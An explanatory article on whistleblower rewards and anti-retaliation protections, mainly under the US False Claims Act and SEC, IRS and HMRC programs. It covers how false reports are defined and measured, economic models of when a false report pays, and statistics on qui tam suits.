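# Whistleblower rewards, legal protections and the risk of false reports

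## How rewards and protections work, and how a report can be wrong

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing inside an organisation to someone with the power to stop it. Authorities rely on whistleblowers because fraud and tax evasion are hard to see from outside. Insiders who see them have strong reasons to keep quiet, since they can lose their jobs and damage their prospects in the industry by reporting. Governments encourage reports in two ways. A reward program pays a person for information, usually with a share of the money the state recovers. Anti-retaliation protection forbids the employer to dismiss or otherwise punish a person for reporting, and offers remedies if the employer does so anyway. The United States uses both. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires only protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that covers some employees of AI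 companies, also provides protection but no rewards.

The usual objection to paying whistleblowers is that people will lie for money. A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing that reaches an authority before anyone has checked it. The question is whether payment and protection bring in more accurate tips or more exaggerated and invented ones.

### Forms of payment, and protection without it

Some whistleblowers earn a share of what a court awards. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the federal government, lets a private person (the "relator") sue the wrongdoer on the government's behalf in a "qui tam" suit. The Justice Department then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the case. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) gives the relator's share as 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the Department intervenes, and 25 to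 30 percent if the relator wins without it.

Under other programs, the whistleblower cannot sue but can give information to an agency, which decides whether to act on it. If the agency collects money, it pays the whistleblower a share. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays 10 to 30 percent once the penalties pass $1 million. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, pays 15 to 30 percent in cases with more than $2 million in dispute. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, adopted a version of the IRS model in late 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025), it now offers 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects, excluding penalties and interest, when a tip leads to at least £1.5 million. HMRC's earlier payments followed no formula and came to about £1 million in 2023/24.

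A third kind of scheme offers a flat or capped sum. The British competition authority paid at most £100,000 for reports of price-fixing until 2023, when it raised the limit to £250,000. South Korea's competition authority started with a cap of $19,000 in 2002, found that too few people came forward, and had raised the cap to $2.8 million by 2012. The size of a reward may also affect who reports. Nyreröd and Spagnolo suspect that low caps attract people who know little and risk little, but not senior staff with good evidence and large salaries. Their argument is based on incentives, and they concede that there is little data on how the smaller schemes perform.

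In the United States, whistleblowers' lawyers are often paid about 30 percent of the reward and nothing if the claim fails, so they have a reason to turn away weak cases before an authority sees them.

Legal protections, unlike rewards, compensate workers for retaliation. A worker who loses a job after making a report can go to a court or tribunal, prove that the employer was retaliating, and ask for lost pay or the job back. The award depends on the harm the employer did to the worker, not on the value of the information, so a tip that exposes a billion-dollar fraud earns no more than a tip about a petty one. The worker usually doesn't have to be right about the wrongdoing. According to *As the FCA and PRA bring in new whistleblowing rules*, an article in the London business newspaper City A.M., British law requires the worker to reasonably believe that wrongdoing has happened, is happening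 or is likely to happen, and that the disclosure is in the public interest. A reasonable-belief standard like this one protects workers who make an honest mistake.

The False Claims Act both gives relators a share of any recovery and makes employers liable for retaliating against them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Qui Tam*. This makes it harder to credit the law's results to the money alone.

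### Fabricated, exaggerated, mistaken, unsubstantiated

People who argue about "false reports" often mean different things by the phrase. Suppose a hospital billing clerk reports the hospital for charging the government for scans it never performed.

- The report is fabricated if she knows it to be untrue: she forged the invoices herself.
- It is exaggerated if it has a true core that she knowingly overstates: she found ten false invoices and reports thousands.
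- It is mistaken if she sincerely believes it and is wrong: she saw two charges for one patient on one day, and the patient did have two scans.
- It is unsubstantiated if the authority could not confirm it: the invoices were false, but the scanner's logs no longer exist.

The word "unsubstantiated" describes the outcome of an inquiry, and a report with that label may still be true. The other words describe what the clerk said and what she believed when she said it, which affects how the law treats her. A relator who lies to a court risks a perjury charge and up to five years in prison. A clerk who misread the invoices has committed no offence, and under a reasonable-belief standard her employer may not punish her. These rules are hard to apply to exaggeration, because the person who exaggerates believes part of the report.

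A reward could in principle increase any of these. It might tempt a few people to forge evidence and a larger number to pass on rumours they half believe. Both would add to the number of wrong tips, but only the forgers would be lying. The remedies also differ, because criminal penalties may deter a forger without improving the judgement of someone who has misunderstood what they saw.

### More true tips, or a more reliable average tip

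A scheme can increase the number of true tips, the number of wrong ones, or both. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a scheme produces more true tips and that it raises the share of tips that are true.

A reward can increase the number of true tips while lowering reliability, the share of tips that are true. In an invented example, an agency receives 100 tips a year, of which 40 are true. The year after it introduces a reward, it receives 300 tips, of which 90 are true. The number of true tips has more than doubled, but reliability has fallen from 40 percent to 30 percent because only 25 percent of the 200 additional tips were true. If the agency had instead offered better protection and prompted 20 more people to report, 15 of them correctly, it would have had 55 true tips and a reliability of about 46 percent. Reliability improves only when the additional people who report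 are right more often than those who were already reporting.

Which measure matters depends on who has to act on the tip. An agency with investigators can accept a low share of true tips as long as checking costs little and the true ones are valuable. Nyreröd and Spagnolo estimate that the average claim to the SEC costs about $2,263 to process and yields about $60,498 in sanctions, while the average claim to the IRS costs $590 and yields $30,664 in tax. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out the harm to firms and people investigated over false tips. Even if the estimates are accurate, most tips could still be wrong. A journalist, investor or member of the public who hears one insider's accusation and cannot check it needs to know how often such accusations turn out to be true.

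### What researchers count instead of accuracy

People outside the agencies can't look up how many tips were true. They learn about the cases that end in a penalty or a lawsuit but rarely see the tips that an agency rejected. The agency itself may not know how many were true, since it can drop a true tip because it lacks staff or proof. Researchers and advocates therefore rely on indirect measures, all of which are biased.

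The most direct substitute is a substantiation rate, the share of tips that an authority confirms. The IRS comes close to publishing one, because it gives its reasons for closing claims. Nyreröd's doctoral thesis, *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, reports that claims closed with a full reward make up only 2 to 5 percent of closures each year. More than 70 percent were too vague to act on or concerned sums below the IRS's threshold for action. In another 2 to 7 percent, and 17 percent in one unusual year, the IRS investigated but collected no extra tax as a result. Claims closed without a full reward are not necessarily false. A vague tip may concern a real fraud, an accurate tip may concern a small one, and an examiner may fail to prove what did happen. A substantiation rate therefore tends to understate how many tips are true. It can also overstate the number if an authority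 confirms only part of an exaggerated report but records the whole report as substantiated.

Researchers can use the Justice Department's decision to intervene in a False Claims Act suit, which means taking the case over, as a sign that the whistleblower was right, though the Department decides before any trial has tested the facts. A refusal to intervene is poorer evidence that the whistleblower was wrong, because the Department also turns down good cases. The law firm Wiley notes in *Key Takeaways from DOJ's FY 2025 False Claims Act Report* that two of the year's largest recoveries came in suits that the Department had declined to join and the whistleblowers took to trial. Money won this way should be treated with some caution, since the year's total includes large judgments still under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug maker Janssen, according to The Anti-Fraud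 Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

Whether a suit settles is an unreliable sign of whether its claim was true. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that only 30 percent of the False Claims Act suits they studied ended in a settlement, and saw this as grounds for concern that cash rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But a whistleblower with a true claim may get no settlement because they lack the documents to prove it, and a company that has done nothing wrong may settle because a defence would cost more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, makes the second point in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), arguing that even meritless cases can extract "enormous settlements". If the Chamber is right, some of the settled suits rested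 on false claims. The number of true claims among the other 70 percent is unknown.

The number of awards greatly understates the number of true tips, because an agency pays only after it has used the information and collected money. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervise banks and markets, reported in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) that fewer than 1 percent of their whistleblowing cases led to a fine. Most of the disclosures led to supervisory action, which would earn a whistleblower nothing under a scheme that pays out of fines. Awards also arrive years after the tips, so dividing this year's awards by this year's tips understates success in a growing program. Counts of refused claims are unreliable too, because one person can file many. Nyreröd mentions someone who had filed 196 award claims with the SEC by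 2014, enough to distort any count of unsuccessful whistleblowers.

The remaining measure, punishment for lying, misses most fabricated reports. A prosecutor has to prove that the person who made a false report knew it was false, and an authority that has rejected a bad tip has little reason to spend money proving it. The measure can also count a true report as false, when officials go after an accuser who is right. In 2008, 2015 and 2016, critics accused the German payments company Wirecard of suspect accounting. Nyreröd and Spagnolo recount that the German financial regulator pursued people for market manipulation after they alleged fraud at the company. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that it could not find $2 billion missing from its accounts.

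### Who says that rewards breed false reports, and who denies it

In 2014, two British regulators, the FCA and PRA, warned that rewards could attract opportunists with speculative rumours, tempt people to entrap colleagues in a crime in order to report it, and make courts doubt witnesses who stood to gain. Compliance Week reported that the British government gave similar reasons against rewards that summer, including a rise in disclosures made for personal gain. The Chamber of Commerce now says that profit-driven relators bring cases that involve no genuine fraud, and the magazine Tax Adviser sees a risk of opportunistic reporting in HMRC's new scheme. Much of this is prediction. The two regulators had visited the American agencies and wrote that none had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of reports. That does little to support rewards, but it also doesn't show a surge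 in opportunistic reports. Official opinion in Britain has since softened. Linklaters' *A price on information* reports that the FCA's chief executive has said he is "not in principle opposed" to paying whistleblowers.

On the other side, the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, states in *The Importance of Rewards* that there is no evidence that rewards cause false reports. Nyreröd and Spagnolo find "little to no evidence" that fabrication is prevalent. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino say more cautiously in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programs. Nyreröd adds that he knows of no reward ever paid on fabricated evidence. Such payments may therefore be rare, although any lie that went undetected would not be recorded as one. This also doesn't show how many fabricated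 tips people send in, since agencies pay no reward for tips they reject. His thesis notes that South Korea restricted rewards under one program to insiders because frivolous claims were wasting its resources, which is some evidence of bad tips, though not of fabricated ones.

The denials are less independent than they look. For their statement about fabrication, Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite the National Whistleblower Center, which cites research from the Stockholm institute that published their paper. Nyreröd writes that his work began when Spagnolo, then his boss, was furious at the regulators' 2014 note and wanted a reply. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) later argued that even important institutions had made claims with no empirical backing. Nyreröd also thanks Stephen Kohn, a prominent whistleblower lawyer, for his enthusiasm about the topic. These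 connections don't make the research wrong, but the two sources should not be counted as separate findings, because their citations lead back to each other.

Both sides have money at stake. Law firms that represent whistleblowers earn their income from a share of the rewards, and the National Whistleblower Center's page refers readers to attorneys and promotes a whistleblower lawyer's handbook. The Chamber represents about 300,000 direct members, many of them potential defendants, and filed its brief to persuade a court that qui tam suits are unconstitutional. The agencies that run reward programs are not neutral judges either, because they may be reluctant to find fault with their own work, as Nyreröd and Spagnolo acknowledge.

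## When a reward makes a false report worth making

An insider who reports for a reward risks retaliation within weeks for money that takes years and often never arrives. Economists who model reward programs calculate what this gamble is worth to someone with a true report and to someone with a false one.

### An honest insider and a liar

Suppose an engineer knows that her firm is cheating the government. Let R be the reward, p the chance that a true report earns it, and L the amount she loses in pay and future work if the firm retaliates. If she cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, she reports when

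p × R > L

A colleague knows of no fraud but could invent one. Let f be the chance that a false report earns the reward, c the cost of making it, q the chance that a court punishes him for it, and S the punishment, expressed in money. He is about to leave the firm anyway, so retaliation doesn't worry him. He reports when

f × R > c + q × S

Suppose the reward is $3 million, retaliation would cost the engineer $500,000, and one true report in five earns the reward. She expects $600,000 from reporting, more than she would lose, so she reports. Her colleague can forge evidence for $10,000, and nobody prosecutes liars, so q × S is zero. If the authority checks so carefully that only one false report in 1,000 earns a reward, he expects $3,000, less than the forgery would cost, and stays silent. If one in 20 earns a reward, he expects $150,000 and reports.

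The reward is the same in both cases, so the quality of the checking decides whether the colleague comes forward. Cutting the reward would be a poor substitute for careful checking. At $1.5 million, the engineer expects $300,000 and keeps quiet, while her colleague still expects $75,000 for a forgery that costs him $10,000. Without careful checking, she needs at least $2.5 million to report and he will do it for anything above $200,000, so any reward that attracts her also attracts him. With careful checking, any reward between $2.5 million and $10 million attracts only her. In general, some reward will attract only the honest insider when f/p is smaller than (c + q × S)/L.

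An authority can also check so strictly that it deters the engineer. If it demands so much documentation that f falls to 0.003 and p falls to 0.15, the colleague expects $9,000 and the engineer expects $450,000, and both stay silent.

### Adding a punishment

With the lax authority, the colleague expects $150,000 from reporting. A conviction for lying would cost him, say, the equivalent of $1 million. If courts convict 2% of liars, his expected punishment is $20,000 and he still reports. If they convict 15%, it is $150,000, and the added cost of the forgery makes him better off silent.

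A larger reward would tempt the employee again. With a $10 million reward, his expected gain from a false report is $500,000, and at the same conviction rate the punishment would have to be equivalent to a loss of about $3.3 million to deter him. Few employees could pay a fine of that size. Spagnolo and colleagues therefore conclude that a program with large rewards needs criminal penalties for fabricated reports.

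Punishment can deter the engineer too. If she faces the same 15 percent risk of conviction, her expected costs rise to $650,000, more than she expects to gain. At a 5 percent risk, they are $550,000 and she still reports. A tougher penalty helps only if courts can tell a liar from an honest person whose case failed.

### Courts that make mistakes

In the model by Spagnolo and colleagues, a firm decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what the firm did and decides whether to accuse it, and every accusation goes to trial. The employee receives the reward if the court convicts the firm. In the simplest version, the court automatically punishes the employee if it acquits the firm. Courts sometimes convict innocent firms and sometimes acquit guilty ones, but the economists assume that they make each mistake less than half the time.

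The employee then compares the odds of winning with the ratio of punishment to reward. A true accusation is worth making if p/(1 − p) is greater than S/R, and a false one if f/(1 − f) is greater than S/R. Suppose courts convict 80 percent of guilty firms and 10 percent of innocent ones. The odds are 4 to 1 for a true accusation and 1 to 9 for a false one. If the punishment is equivalent to a $1 million fine, any reward between $250,000 and $9 million makes only true accusations worthwhile. Below that range, nobody reports and firms break the law freely. Above it, employees accuse every firm, guilty or not. Doubling the punishment doubles both limits, so a government can safely pay more if it also punishes lying more severely. At these conviction rates, a reward equal to the punishment always falls inside the range.

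Retaliation raises the cost of reporting for both honest and lying employees. Nobody reports unless the reward is well above the expected loss, and the safe reward becomes R = S + 2L. With a $1 million punishment (S) and the engineer's $500,000 loss (L), the reward is $2 million.

These formulas assume that a true accusation succeeds more often than it fails, which limits their usefulness. The engineer's chance of success was one in five. If every failed report brought automatic punishment, a reward equal to the punishment would leave her with an expected loss even without retaliation. A more realistic version of the model adds a second trial, in which a court decides whether the employee lied, so the firm and the employee can both avoid punishment. That removes the automatic punishment but keeps the assumption about true accusations. At the IRS, which rarely pays a full reward, a true report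 probably succeeds well under half the time.

The directions of the effects are more dependable than the formulas:

| Change | Honest insider | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | More likely to report | More likely to report |
| Better protection from retaliation | More likely to report | More likely to report |
| Tougher punishment for lying | Less likely to report | Less likely to report |
| Stricter standard of proof against the firm | Less likely to report | Less likely to report |
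| More accurate courts | More likely to report | Less likely to report |

(The 2017 working paper's own table gives the opposite sign for protection, but its formulas imply the effect shown here.)

Only greater accuracy in court encourages truthful reports while discouraging false ones. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent firms but lets more guilty ones go, and if a government makes it too strict, everyone may stop reporting. Courts may also tighten the standard on their own when a witness stands to gain from a conviction. Spagnolo and colleagues think this is one reason officials in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division opposed a proposal to pay for reports of price-fixing.

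Their advice, which follows from the table, is that a country that pays large rewards should punish fabrication severely and have courts that seldom make mistakes. They say in a summary for VoxEU, an economic policy website, that countries with inaccurate courts should avoid rewards altogether. They also suggest that perjury and defamation laws explain why American programs have seen so little fabrication, and that milder penalties may explain Europe's reluctance to pay. Both suggestions are plausible, but a model can't confirm them, and the economists ask the agencies to release the data needed to test them.

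An employee with evidence can also sell their silence to the firm. Spagnolo and colleagues model this by letting managers offer a promotion or a bribe to anyone who complains internally. A guilty firm will pay up to the fine it expects. If courts convict 80 percent of guilty firms, the reward equals the punishment for lying, and employees lose nothing by complaining internally, the reward would have to be a third larger than the fine to outbid the managers, which is impossible in a program that pays a share of the fine. The economists therefore oppose making employees report internally before they qualify for a reward, at least where senior managers are the wrongdoers.

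### Why more false reports can call for a larger reward

False reports also weaken a firm's reasons to obey the law. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2016) looked for the reward that leaves society best off when employees suffer personally for reporting and false reports sometimes succeed. He found that as false reports become more likely to succeed, the best reward first rises and then drops to zero.

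*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) explains this surprising rise. A firm obeys the law to reduce its risk of a fine, but obedience reduces that risk less if employees can get innocent firms fined. In an invented case, the fine is $10 million, and a guilty firm has a 50 percent chance of paying it while an innocent one has a 5 percent chance. Obeying the law saves the firm $4.5 million on average, so a firm that could gain $4 million by cheating will stay honest. If lies become more convincing and the innocent firm's risk rises to 20 percent, obedience saves only $3 million and the firm cheats. If the government then raises the reward, more people report, and the risks rise to 70 percent for a guilty firm and 25 percent for an innocent one. Obedience again saves $4.5 million, so the firm stays honest.

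A larger reward works only because it brings in true reports faster than false ones, and Givati's model implies that it does so up to a point. Once false reports succeed often enough, any reward large enough to deter the firm would also be very likely to prompt a false report. The best policy is then to pay nothing and accept that some firms will break the law. When false reports rarely succeed, Givati finds that rewards are better than hiring more investigators, because a reward only moves money from one person to another, whereas an investigator's working hours are used up.

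Givati and Spagnolo's group address different problems. Givati wants to deter crime at the lowest social cost, and his main model includes no punishment for failed reports, though an extension adds one. An agency that followed his advice could deter more fraud even as the share of true tips it received fell. Spagnolo and colleagues look for a program in which employees accuse only guilty firms, and they rely on punishing liars to achieve it. Where courts can't catch liars, Givati's larger reward harms the innocent firms in the example by raising their risk of a fine from 20 to 25 percent.

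His model also implies that the size of the reward should depend on who is reporting and on the offence. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, because the young employee has more future work to lose. Minor offences may need larger rewards than serious ones, since the fines for them are often low and firms will ignore a low fine unless they expect to be caught. He found neither factor in the SEC's and IRS's rules for setting awards.

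### Suits in court or tips to an agency

The chance that a lie succeeds, treated as fixed so far, in practice depends partly on how many tips arrive, because an agency with a fixed staff checks each one less carefully as the number grows. Casey and Niblett modeled this problem in *Noise Reduction* (2014) and compared suits under the False Claims Act with tips to the SEC.

Casey and Niblett imagine 1,000 firms that each hold a $20 million government contract. A hundred of the firms could gain $6 million each by lying about the quality of their materials. A firm that the government catches pays $20 million, but the government can afford only 50 investigations. If it picks firms at random, a cheat has a 5 percent chance of being caught and expects to pay $1 million, so all 100 cheat. Tips help only if the government can tell good ones from bad. If it receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate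 ones and investigates 50 at random, it catches 10 cheats on average. Each cheat then faces a 10 percent risk and expects to pay $2 million, so cheating is still profitable. (Casey and Niblett put the figure at $4 million by using the share of investigations that find fraud, which doesn't change the conclusion.) If the government receives only 50 tips, all accurate, it can investigate every one. Each cheat then faces a 50 percent risk and expects to pay $10 million, so cheating is no longer profitable.

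The informants in this model have either strong evidence, which is always right, or a rumour, which is right 10 percent of the time. Reporting costs either kind of informant $250,000 in damage to their career. The outcome depends on the share of the $20 million that the government offers:

- At 1 percent, strong evidence is worth $200,000 and nobody reports.
- At 10 percent, strong evidence is worth $2 million and a rumour $200,000, so only people with strong evidence report.
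- At 25 percent, a rumour is worth $500,000 and everyone reports.

The cut-off for rumours, 12.5 percent, is below the minimum share that the False Claims Act pays. Casey and Niblett argue that the Act still keeps rumours out, because a lawsuit costs more when it fails. The whistleblower must persuade a lawyer to take the case, satisfy a judge that the claim meets the legal requirements, and convince the Justice Department to join. If the Department declines, the whistleblower has to pay for the rest of the case and may owe the defendant's costs. Suppose losing costs an extra $300,000, which someone with strong evidence never has to pay. At a 25 percent share, someone with a rumour now has an expected reward of $500,000 and expected costs of $520,000, and so does not sue.

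A whistleblower can send a tip to the SEC anonymously and without the cost of a lawsuit. Casey and Niblett predicted that the SEC's program would therefore attract weaker information than the False Claims Act does. The SEC's inspector general had taken the opposite view in 2013 and decided not to recommend private suits, partly because they "could attract unscrupulous bounty hunters". They disagree about whether the costs of a lawsuit deter people with weak claims more than the chance to sue attracts them, which only data on real suits can settle.

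By the same reasoning, anti-retaliation protection can encourage weak reports, because it lowers the $250,000 cost for people with rumours as well as for people with strong evidence. If protection were perfect and reporting cost nothing, even a tiny reward would bring in every rumour. Casey and Niblett don't oppose protection, but they think a government that lowers this cost should add another that falls mainly on weak claims.

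The exact cut-offs are only illustrative, because they depend on the assumed figures. If rumours were right 4 percent of the time instead of 10, they wouldn't be worth reporting even for a 30 percent share. If the case were worth $200 million instead of $20 million, a rumour would be worth reporting for any share above 1.25 percent. The effect of case size matters in practice because a percentage reward attracts the weakest claims in the largest cases.

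The article uses the SEC as an example of an overloaded agency. Harry Markopolos warned it for nine years about the fraudulent investment manager Bernard Madoff and showed that Madoff's claimed strategy was mathematically impossible, but the SEC failed to uncover the fraud. The case shows that an agency can waste an excellent tip. It provides little evidence about rewards, because the SEC had no general power to pay for such tips at the time.

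### Grudges, exaggeration and honest mistakes

All three models assume that the whistleblower weighs money against costs. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that some people report out of conscience and others out of revenge. Those who report out of conscience may be more accurate, since they probably have a reason to believe the accusation. Someone who wants to hurt a former employer may be happy with an investigation even if it finds nothing. Casey and Niblett mention Australia's benefits agency, which received about 2,115 unpaid, anonymous tips a week about benefit claimants. In 2010 the tips led it to review more than 43,000 cases and reduce payments in 7,954, fewer than one in five of those reviewed. The other tips weren't all false, but a scheme can evidently attract many accusations that come to nothing without offering money.

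Employers may react to rewards in ways that these models ignore. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, consider firms that choose between job applicants partly by how likely each is to become a whistleblower. These firms pass over some of the more productive applicants, and a government that sets rewards has to take this loss into account.

A more serious omission from the models is exaggeration. An insider can make a report or stay silent, but can't exaggerate a true one. Suppose the engineer has evidence of two faulty shipments and reports 200. If the larger number raises her chance of a reward by five percentage points, perhaps because a busy agency is more likely to notice her tip, it is worth $150,000 to her, as much as her colleague's forgery was worth to him. Exaggerating takes her no effort, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she knew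 the number was wrong when she was right that the firm was cheating. A tougher penalty for lying has little effect if the chance of conviction is close to zero. Paying a share of the money recovered limits the temptation somewhat, since she earns nothing for the 198 shipments that investigators can't find.

Penalties for lying don't deter honest mistakes either, because someone who is sincerely mistaken weighs p × R against L just as the engineer does. They will fear the punishment only if they think a court might take them for a liar, and that fear will also silence people who are right. The costs of a lawsuit are a better deterrent, but only for people who know their evidence is weak. In Casey and Niblett's example, someone whose rumour has a 10 percent chance of being right, but who thinks the chance is 50 percent, would value it at $1 million under a 10 percent share and report it.

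A reward may even create mistaken beliefs. Spagnolo and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who doubts that the SEC's program will produce many outright fabrications but thinks a large bounty could lead people to "view honest conduct as suspicious". Psychologists have raised a similar concern about criminal informants. The University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information* (2009) describes an experiment by Jessica Swanner and Denise Beike on whether people will falsely claim that someone else has confessed. Beike had expected an incentive to produce more true statements, but she said it brought forward "not the reluctant informant, but the opportunistic". She and Swanner warned that informants may lie or come to believe a falsehood about another person. Their experiment dealt with reports of what someone else had said, which are harder to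 check than an employee's invoices or emails.

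## Whistleblower suits under the US False Claims Act

Casey and Niblett predicted that the expense of a lawsuit would deter people who had only a rumour. The False Claims Act is well suited to testing this because whistleblowers have filed more than 18,000 suits under it since Congress rewrote it in 1986, and most of those suits, unlike tips to an agency, leave a public record once the first investigation ends.

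Congress passed the Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army during the Civil War. It let private citizens sue and keep half of what the government recovered. According to Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority*, an analysis for lawyers, this led to abuse, and in 1943 Congress cut relators' powers and ended guaranteed payments. Suits almost disappeared. The 1986 amendments, a response to scandals over defence contracts, set relators' share of the recovery at today's 15 to 30 percent. They also raised what a liable company owes from double to triple the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim. Triple damages give relators more to win and companies more reason to settle a doubtful case.

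### From a sealed complaint to a payment

A relator files a complaint in a federal district court and sends the Justice Department a copy, along with substantially all of his or her evidence. The court keeps the complaint under seal so that the company doesn't learn of the suit while the Department investigates. A relator who discusses the suit in public may lose the case for that reason alone. The seal makes the suit of little use, at least at first, to someone who mainly wants to embarrass an employer.

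The Department has 60 days to investigate but can ask for more time. Heese and colleagues report that most suits stay sealed for about two years. Investigators interview the relator and other witnesses and subpoena the company's records. This is probably the most dangerous stage for someone who has forged evidence, because investigators can compare the relator's documents with the company's own.

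The Department then decides whether to intervene, which it does in about a quarter of cases. If it declines, the relator can continue alone for a larger share of any recovery but has to pay for the case. Once the court lifts the seal, the company can see the accusation and ask the judge to dismiss it.

The company usually argues for dismissal under Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires anyone alleging fraud to give particulars, such as who made the false claim, when, and what was false about it. Someone with only a rumour will struggle to meet this requirement, but a liar could invent the details, since the judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true. An honest nurse who saw doctors order needless scans but never saw the bills might not meet it.

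The Act also has rules against copying. *Qui Tam* describes a first-to-file bar, which stops a second relator from suing over the same fraud, and a public disclosure bar, which stops suits based on information that is already public unless the relator is an "original source". These rules keep people from collecting a reward for repeating what others have already reported. They do little to make accusations more accurate, because a copied accusation can still be true.

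The suit against the cyclist Lance Armstrong shows that a true accusation may not make a successful claim. Floyd Landis, a former team-mate, sued in June 2010, alleging that Armstrong and others had taken sponsorship money from the US Postal Service while falsely promising that nobody on the team was doping. Armstrong confessed on television in January 2013, and the Department of Justice took over the suit the next month. Casey and Niblett point out that the court still had to decide whether the conduct was a false claim in the legal sense and whether it had caused the Postal Service any loss. Landis could also have received nothing if his information was already public and he was not its original source.

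A relator who pursues a suit without the government and loses may have to pay the company's legal fees, but only if the suit was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. This rule is close to the one that follows from Casey and Niblett's model, since it spares an honest relator whose case fails.

In the suits that Heese and colleagues studied, successful relators waited an average of four years after filing to be paid.

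### When the government ends a suit itself

The Department can also dismiss a suit against the relator's wishes, even after declining to take part, provided that the court offers the relator a hearing. An appeals court upheld one such dismissal in November 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a case about the trials of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The facts below come from Judge Willett's opinion (2026).

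Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the trial sites, hired Brook Jackson in September 2020 to oversee testing sites, recruitment and quality. She thought the sites were breaking the trial's rules and told her supervisors so several times. About two weeks into the job, she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

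In January 2021 she sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor. The Department declined to join, and a judge dismissed the complaint but later let her rewrite it. In the new version, she alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious side effects. The Department then stepped in to end the case. It said her claims had no merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the litigation would burden three government bodies.

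No court decided whether the data were false, and nobody found that Jackson had lied, though critics of rewards could easily count this as a false report. The government's reasons included policy and cost as well as the merits of her claims, and the policy and cost reasons would apply equally to a true accusation. Her separate retaliation claim also failed, because the trial judge found that she hadn't adequately alleged that she had done anything the Act protects or that Ventavia knew she had.

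A relator who forges evidence can escape notice in much the same way, because the Department can decline the suit and the relator can drop it without any finding about the evidence. The Department's annual statistics cover suits and money but not relators who were caught lying.

### A record number of suits

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, the most ever, up from the previous record of 980 a year earlier. The table draws on the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, which go back to 1987. The money in each row comes mostly from suits that whistleblowers filed in earlier years.

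| Fiscal year | New whistleblower suits | Recoveries with the Department ($ million) | Recoveries without it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1997 | 548 | 622 | 6 |
| 2013 | 757 | 2,825 | 204 |
| 2022 | 660 | 807 | 1,199 |
| 2023 | 712 | 2,029 | 500 |
| 2024 | 980 | 2,318 | 312 |
| 2025 | 1,297 | 3,052 | 2,288 |

Health care has long dominated these suits, but it accounts for little of the recent growth. Between 2023 and 2025 the annual number of suits rose by 585. Federal health programs accounted for 110 of that increase, defence for one, and the rest of the government for 474. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions fraud in pandemic programs and evasion of customs duties among its concerns, and either might explain part of the increase. The figures don't show how many of the new relators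 were insiders or how many of their claims were true. It will take years to find out, since most of the suits are probably still sealed.

Much of the $2.3 billion that relators won in 2025 without the Department, in suits it declined to join, may never reach the Treasury. The total includes the $1.6 billion verdict that Janssen has appealed. Relators who win alone are entitled to at least 25 percent, which would have come to more than $570 million, but the table lists only $44 million in rewards. The Department calculates rewards from money actually collected, so companies had probably paid only a small part of the total.

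Since 1986, relators have recovered about $7.9 billion in suits that the Justice Department did not join and $53.1 billion in suits that it did. In the suits it joined, their rewards came to 16 percent of the recoveries, close to the legal minimum.

### Were the declined suits baseless?

Critics can point to how rarely suits succeed when the Department declines to join them. The legal scholar David Kwok, whose count Casey and Niblett quote, examined outcomes up to September 2009. The government had won a settlement or judgment in 1,076 of the 1,134 suits that the Department joined (95 percent), but in only 239 of the 3,920 that it declined (6 percent). For suits between 2009 and mid-2020, Mondaq gives settlement rates of roughly 90 percent for joined suits and 10 percent for declined ones. Because the Department declines about three suits in four, these figures may seem to show that most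 relators had no case.

Part of that gap must reflect the quality of the suits, since the Department has investigated each one, often for years, and presumably does better than chance at choosing the strong ones. But intervention also helps a suit to succeed. The Department brings lawyers, money and authority, and a company that does business with the government has good reason to settle with it. A relator whose suit the Department has declined may be unable to pay for a trial, even if the evidence is good.

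Many declined suits can be sound even if few succeed. Suppose that relators file 100 suits, of which 50 are sound, and the Department has the staff for 25. It picks 25 sound ones and wins them all, which leaves 25 sound suits among the 75 it declines. Only ten of those relators can afford to continue, and six win. The success rate for declined suits is therefore 8 percent, although a third of them were sound.

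The Department's decisions depend partly on factors other than merit. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, found "substantial evidence" that they also respond to limited resources and to the defendant's identity and corporate power. The Department also responds to court rulings that weaken its control over settlements. Without that control, a relator and a company can agree to a settlement that suits them both and binds the government. Because these factors can change the Department's decision, a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that it thought the relator was dishonest.

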